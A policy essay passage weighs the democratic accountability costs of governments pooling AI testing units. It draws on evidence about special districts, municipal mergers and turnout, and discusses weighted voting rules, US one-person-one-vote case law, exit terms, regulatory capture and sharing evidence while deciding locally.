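Every government that joins a pool gives up some control over the testers it pays for. Opponents of consolidation think this loss can outweigh the savings. They argue that voters control a public service only if they can see who is responsible for it and remove that person. Member governments, not voters, appoint the boards of most joint bodies, so a city that hands AI oversight to such a body takes it out of its voters' control.

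Researchers have gathered evidence on each step of this argument, nearly all of it from bodies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Elected boards that few people watch

Elections are not enough to make a public body accountable. California's independent special districts are single-purpose local governments that provide services such as water, parks or fire protection, and voters elect most of their boards. The Little Hoover Commission (2000), a state oversight agency, examined more than 2,200 of them and concluded that the public and policymakers often did not notice them.

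In Sacramento County between 1983 and 1998, city council seats attracted an average of 2.7 candidates and special district seats 1.7. Only one candidate filed for the twelve resource conservation board seats that came up in those years. The Little Hoover Commission also calculated the votes cast as a share of those possible if every registered voter had voted for every open seat. That share was 55% for city councils and 45% for special districts in the general elections of 1990 to 1998, and 38% and 17% in the odd-numbered years from 1983 to 1987.

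Those numbers describe one county more than 25 years ago, but the problem also occurred elsewhere. Over several years, the elected board of the Water Replenishment District of Southern California, which managed groundwater for 3.5 million people, built up reserves so large that they shocked officials in the cities it served. Eight of those cities filed four lawsuits against the district and its directors. More recently, Public Interest Network (2017) checked what 79 special districts put online about their finances and found that the great majority did little to show residents where the money went. Even so, when the Little Hoover Commission (2017) returned to the subject, it considered some drastic remedies but decided to leave the decisions to local people.

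Voters therefore need more than the right to elect a board. An elected AI oversight board would probably be even more obscure than a parks board, because most people do not know when software has assessed them. Vendors might have the strongest reasons to run for a seat. But obscurity is also a problem when a city works alone. A tenant rejected by a screening program could seldom name the local official responsible for checking it, and most places have no such official.

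### Appointed boards and the councils behind them

The opponents are right that member governments appoint most joint boards. Voters still have some indirect control over the boards, because they elect the council, which chooses its representative and can usually replace that person. This control depends on how well the council knows what its representative is doing.

*Governing inter-municipal partnerships in the Netherlands* (Veenendaal, 2023) examines six joint bodies that serve the city of Leiden and seven smaller municipalities. Veenendaal interviewed nine mayors and aldermen, who run the municipalities and sit on the joint boards, and three of the bodies' senior officials. Dutch municipalities spent about 8% of their budgets on such partnerships in 2005 and 25–30% in 2021.

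The interviewees agreed that councillors, who have other jobs, could not follow what the joint bodies did. The documents were too technical, and the public board meetings mostly approved deals members had already made in private. One interviewee found this convenient: "if you present it convincingly the municipal council will always agree". Board members could also justify a bad deal to their council by saying that the joint body's interests had required it.

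The interviewees saw much less of a problem at two of the six bodies, which collect local taxes and provide environmental services. Other authorities had already set their policy, and members rarely disagreed about how to apply it. A laboratory that only tests AI systems would be more like these two bodies than like the regional health service, whose board also makes policy.

Twelve interviews in one region cannot show how common the problem is. *Inter-municipal cooperation*, a conference paper using data from all Dutch municipalities, found little evidence of a systematic democratic deficit in their representative institutions. But Veenendaal's interviewees were largely describing their own lack of accountability, which they had little reason to exaggerate. Some suggested that councils give their representatives a specific mandate in advance, or that all the member councils meet together,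 but they expected either measure to help only a little.

### Size, confidence and turnout

Researchers have mostly studied mergers to find out whether voters lose something when governments grow. The best-known case is again Denmark's 2007 reform, which Lassen and Serritzlew (2011) used in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy* to measure internal political efficacy, meaning people's confidence that they can understand politics and take part in it.

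They had already reported the numbers in a Danish article, *Kommunalreformen og lokalpolitisk effektivitetsfølelse* (2010). Interviewers questioned 2,763 people in 2001 and another 1,233 about a year after the mergers. Each person received a score between 5 and 25 based on five questions, such as whether they felt well qualified to take part in local politics. The average was about 16. Lassen and Serritzlew matched similar respondents and then used difference-in-differences, as the study of Danish spending did. The mergers lowered confidence by 1.3 points, a little over a quarter of the standard deviation in the first survey. The fall was larger where the population had grown more.

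The estimate was only about 0.75 points without the matching, so it depends a good deal on the method. Lassen and Serritzlew called the change a real drawback of the reform, but far from a crisis of democracy.

Municipal mergers also tend to reduce voter turnout. *Is small beautiful?* (Allers, de Natris and colleagues, 2021) found that Dutch mergers between 1986 and 2018 cut turnout by 2.2 percentage points in local elections and 0.7 points in national ones, and that the effect lasted for at least five elections. *Effects of municipal mergers on voter turnout* (Lapointe, Saarimaa and Tukiainen, 2018) covered two elections before a wave of Finnish mergers and three after it. Turnout fell by four points, from about 69%, in municipalities that were small compared with their merger partners, and hardly changed in the large ones. Local services deteriorated most in small merged municipalities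 that had lost representation, according to *Municipal mergers decreased voter turnout*, from the Finnish research institute VATT.

How governments merge seems to matter as much as how large they become. *Process matters* (Bolgherini and Paparo, 2023) compared mergers in ten European countries and found that a municipality's final size did not predict turnout. Turnout was lower when a national government had imposed the merger and higher when the municipalities had similar populations before it. *Does municipal amalgamation affect trust in local politicians?* (Solvang, Saglie and Winsvold, 2023) found no significant loss of political trust in Norway. A Danish thesis, *The Effects of Sub-national Government Consolidations*, suggests that people's support for local politics fell because their administration moved further away, not because the population grew.

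Most of this evidence concerns governments that disappeared, whereas a pool shares one function and leaves its members in place. France offers a closer comparison. Its municipalities keep their own councils but belong to groups that run some services together. Once a group has 50,000 people, it can choose a closer form of cooperation, in which it receives larger state grants and takes over the local business tax. In *The political cost of integration* (2025), di Porto, Parenti and Paty used this population threshold to estimate that closer cooperation lowered turnout in municipal elections by 1.9 percentage points in 2001, 1.5 in 2008 and 2.0 in 2014. The effect persisted in 2014 even though voters chose the joint councillors directly for the first time that year.

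One weakness is that the comparison included groups far from the threshold. In 2001 the closely integrated groups averaged about 179,000 people and the others about 22,000, so some of the gap may reflect differences between cities and small towns.

A joint AI testing unit would take no taxes or services away from its members, so it would probably have no measurable effect on turnout, but it might still be unpopular. In *Citizens' preferences for inter-municipal cooperation in rural areas*, a survey of three rural German counties, the belief that cooperation reduces citizens' influence and control lowered support for it more than any other factor.

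### Holding the company to account

Voters need the power to remove council members, but they also need a council that can check companies. Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew trace this distinction to *Size and Democracy* (1973), in which Robert Dahl and Edward Tufte separated a government's capacity to deal with problems from its citizens' ability to control it. Larger governments usually have more capacity, while people in smaller ones usually have more influence over decisions.

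Suppose a town buys a benefits chatbot after reading the vendor's own test results. The chatbot gives wrong advice, people lose money, and voters replace the council. The new council is no better able to check a vendor's results, so it may make the same mistake. Voters can hold each council accountable, but neither has the means to make the decision well. A joint unit that tested the chatbot would provide those means and let voters judge whether the council had acted sensibly on the result.

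Governments that cannot test AI systems alone have a good reason to share the experts who investigate them. They have a much weaker reason to share the decision, because a council with a reliable report can decide for itself. The case for sharing experts is also weaker where a government has a realistic alternative. A large state can check most commercial products alone, and a city may need only one hired expert for a simple tool. But for frontier models, and for the smallest governments, the alternative to a joint test is usually no test.

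Some political scientists also expect larger jurisdictions to attract more serious news coverage, which would make officials in a pooled body easier to watch. California's water boards suggest that a specialist body may not get this coverage.

### Five members and sixteen million people

How much control each member keeps depends partly on the board's voting rules. The five governments in the earlier example have 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 million people, and they share the cost in proportion to population.

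If each member has one vote, the two smallest hold 40% of the votes and pay 12.5% of the costs. Together with the government of two million people, they form a majority that pays a quarter of the costs and can commit the other two members to more spending.

If votes follow population, the largest member holds exactly half. A proposal needs more than half, so the largest member cannot pass anything alone but can block everything, even when the other four agree. It can pass a proposal with the support of any one other member, so the other four have equal influence whatever their share of the votes. The government of four million people has no more influence than a government of one million, although it pays four times as much.

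The lawyer John Banzhaf made a similar criticism of weighted voting on New York county boards in 1965. His method is to list the ways the other members could vote and count how often one member's vote would change the result. With five members, the other four can vote in 16 ways.

| Rule | Largest member's vote decides | Each other member's vote decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 6 times in 16 | 6 times in 16 | Members paying 25% can outvote those paying 75% |
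| Votes by population | 15 times in 16 | 1 time in 16 | The largest can block anything |
| Three members with more than half the population | 11 times in 16 | 3 times in 16 | The largest can still block anything |
| Three members with at least half the population | 10 times in 16 | 4 times in 16 | The others can overrule the largest only if all four agree |

The last two rules are double majorities, which require both enough members and enough people. They prevent a few small members from spending everyone else's money, and they give the largest member a reason to find at least two allies. In this pool, whether a rule says "more than half" or "at least half" decides whether the largest member has a veto. The EU's Council of Ministers passes most laws by a double majority of 55% of member states with 65% of the population. The EU also requires at least four countries in any blocking minority,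 so that a few big countries can't block a law by themselves.

Members may seldom use these rules. The Leiden bodies had weighted votes, but interviewees told Veenendaal that the boards never counted them because members settled their differences beforehand. The weights still affected those private talks, since everyone knew who would win a vote. A pool should therefore choose its rules with this bargaining in mind, and keep what matters most to small members, such as a guaranteed share of the tests, out of it.

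### One person, one vote

In the United States, giving a county of one million people the same vote as a county of eight million might raise a constitutional problem. *Avery v. Midland County* (1968) concerned a Texas county that elected four commissioners from separate districts, one of which held about 95% of the population. The Supreme Court ruled that when voters elect a local government with general powers from districts, the districts must have roughly equal populations. It left open whether the rule covered a special-purpose body whose work affects some people much more than others.

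In *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a California water district with just 77 residents to let only landowners vote for its board, with more votes for owners of more valuable land. The Court made this exception to "one person, one vote" because the district had a narrow purpose, supplying water for farming, and charged landowners for its work. An AI oversight body would have trouble using the exception, since the software it tests can affect anyone who applies for a job or a home. Giving more votes to those who pay most could also give extra votes to the companies being tested.

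Most pools can avoid the one-person, one-vote issue by having members appoint the board. In *Sailors v. Board of Education* (1967), the Supreme Court let Michigan's local school boards choose a county board with one vote each, whatever their size, because it considered this an appointment and not an election. But in *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989), it struck down the voting arrangement of a powerful New York City board. Each borough president had an automatic seat and one vote, although Brooklyn had more than six times as many people as Staten Island. The Court's reason was that voters filled those seats whenever they elected a borough president. A joint AI board that gave a seat to every member's mayor, and had broad power over private companies, might lose a similar case. It would be safer to let each council choose its representative and to limit the board to testing.

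### Leaving

A member that keeps losing votes can leave, and the threat of leaving may restrain the others more than any voting rule. But the threat is much stronger when it comes from a large member. In the earlier example, the others lose nothing if one of the two smallest members leaves, but they are $2.1 million a year short if the largest does. Easy exit therefore gives the largest member strong influence over the pool even when every member has one vote.

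Letting the main funder leave on 90 days' notice also makes the pool hard to run. An engineer considering leaving a private company will want to know how long the new job is likely to last. Landlords and cloud computing providers offer better prices for long contracts, but the unit cannot safely sign them. Requiring two years' notice from the largest member would protect the unit from a $4.2 million gap while it looked for new members or let contracts run out.

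If the notice period is long, voters who elect a council that opposes the pool may still have to pay for it during half of that council's term. Members can limit this in several ways, and the right choice depends on what they most want to protect.

| Exit term | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice | A new council's freedom to change course | Staff and suppliers cannot rely on the pool |
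| Two years' notice | Jobs and contracts | A new council pays for its predecessor's choice |
| Sunset date, when the agreement ends unless members renew it | A regular public decision on whether the pool is worth keeping | Staff start to leave as the date approaches |
| Opt-out from a single rule | A member's own policy | Companies face more varied rules |

If politicians do nothing, a pool with a notice period continues, so a poor one can survive through neglect. A sunset date creates the opposite risk, that a good pool ends because a legislature ran out of time. Requiring renewal every six years, with the vote due two years before the agreement expires, would reduce both risks. An agreement between American states needs clear exit terms in any case, as New Jersey's departure from the Waterfront Commission showed.

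A member that rejects one testing method still has to pay for the unit's staff, so opt-outs have little effect on the unit's budget. A pool can therefore let members opt out of a rule easily but require them to withdraw their funding slowly.

Di Porto and colleagues note that French law lets a municipality leave its group only if it lies on the group's border, which prevents gaps in the group's territory. An AI unit has no territory to keep together, so it doesn't need such a rule.

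Leiden and three other municipalities shared an office for computing, staffing and legal advice, but they wanted different levels of service. As a compromise between staying and leaving, they decided that the city of Leiden would absorb the office and the other three would buy what they needed from it. A small government that wants two AI tests a year might like this arrangement, but it would have no vote on what the unit did next, and the host city would have to cover the fixed costs if its customers stopped buying.

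### Capture and shared mistakes

A company that wants lenient treatment has to win over only one joint board instead of five agencies. The dispute on the South Coast air quality board showed how much can depend on a single seat. Companies can also gain influence through staff, because specialist testers may have few other employers besides the companies they test.

Separate agencies can be even easier to influence, often without any lobbying. An agency with no engineers has to accept the vendor's account of its own product, and a small city may hear from no one else. A joint unit can afford staff who can tell when an explanation is wrong. It can also ban them from taking jobs with companies they have recently tested, a rule that a town with one technologist could hardly enforce without losing its only candidate for the post.

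The better argument for separate agencies is that if the same software is sold everywhere, one agency that finds a flaw and publishes it protects residents of every jurisdiction. Suppose five small teams each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. A joint team with a 10% chance of missing the flaw does better than any one of the small teams, but if it misses the flaw, there is no other team to catch it.

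This calculation assumes that all five teams would exist. If only the largest government would have hired one, the chance of missing the flaw without a pool is 30%, and the joint team cuts it to 10%. The teams' errors are also unlikely to be independent, because teams that use the same testing software, copy each other's methods and rely on the same vendor documents will often make the same mistakes. But international tests of the same AI model have produced different results when teams changed small details, so a second team can still catch flaws the first one missed.

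Members can recover some of the missing independence by paying an outside laboratory to repeat some evaluations. Repeating two of the eight annual evaluations in the earlier example, at $0.1 million each, would raise the bill by about 4%. The unit should choose to recheck the results most likely to lead to penalties, since a false alarm could start five lawsuits against a company that had done nothing wrong. It should also keep a list of every government that used each report, so that it can tell them all when it finds an error.

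### Who chooses the tests

Large members will probably influence the list of tests regardless of the charter. In the Leiden bodies, larger municipalities usually filled the small boards that ran daily business, and Veenendaal heard that these municipalities had often agreed on a proposal before the full board saw it. An AI unit's director would likewise have reason to listen to a member that pays half the budget.

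This is a problem for small members only when their needs differ from those of large ones. If a large state asks for a test of widely used hiring software, its neighbours get a report they probably wanted anyway. But it would be much less likely to ask for a test of a translation tool in a language that only a small member's residents speak. Guaranteeing each member one test of its choice would protect the small ones, and this took up only about a tenth of the bill in the earlier example. The unit could also publish its queue and give a reason whenever a test moved up or down.

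Small governments could also pool with others of similar size. The ten-country study by Bolgherini and Paparo gives this some support, though its evidence is about turnout after mergers. But leaving out the largest member would nearly double the bills of the other four, so most small governments should probably accept a dominant partner and negotiate hard over guaranteed tests.

### Sharing evidence and deciding locally

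The obvious compromise is for members to share testers but keep control of their own rules and penalties. Voters can then identify the official who makes each decision, and that official can use facts they could not have gathered alone. A company that won over the joint board could distort a report, but it would still have to persuade each member's regulator, and a suspicious member could ask another laboratory for a second test. A member that left would lose the joint reports but keep all its legal powers.

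For pooled oversight to work, each member should have to publish a response to every serious finding within a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, and name the official responsible. Deciding to do nothing would count as a response, but the official would have to explain why. Residents would then know more about who oversees AI than they do in most places now.

The compromise leaves members without a common rule, so a vendor may face five legal limits for one product, and a small vendor may decide not to sell in the smallest markets. Residents of neighbouring states may also get different protection from the same faulty software. Even where the laws match, a town can do little with a damning report if it has no lawyer free to use it. Members could share a litigator as well as a laboratory, but each would still have to decide whether to sue.

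Members also cannot keep every political choice for themselves, because someone at the joint unit has to decide which groups to compare and which errors to count. If the unit never checks how a chatbot answers questions in Vietnamese, no council can decide whether the answers are good enough. Members can reduce the unit's influence by approving the test plan in advance, but a council without specialists may not notice what the plan leaves out.

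The compromise works least well for frontier models. A council can reject a chatbot or fine an employer within its own borders, but a developer usually releases one model to everyone. If five governments disagreed about its safety, they could not each get a different release. They would have to delegate the decision to a joint body or leave it to whichever government had the most leverage over the developer. In either case, most of their voters would have little say.
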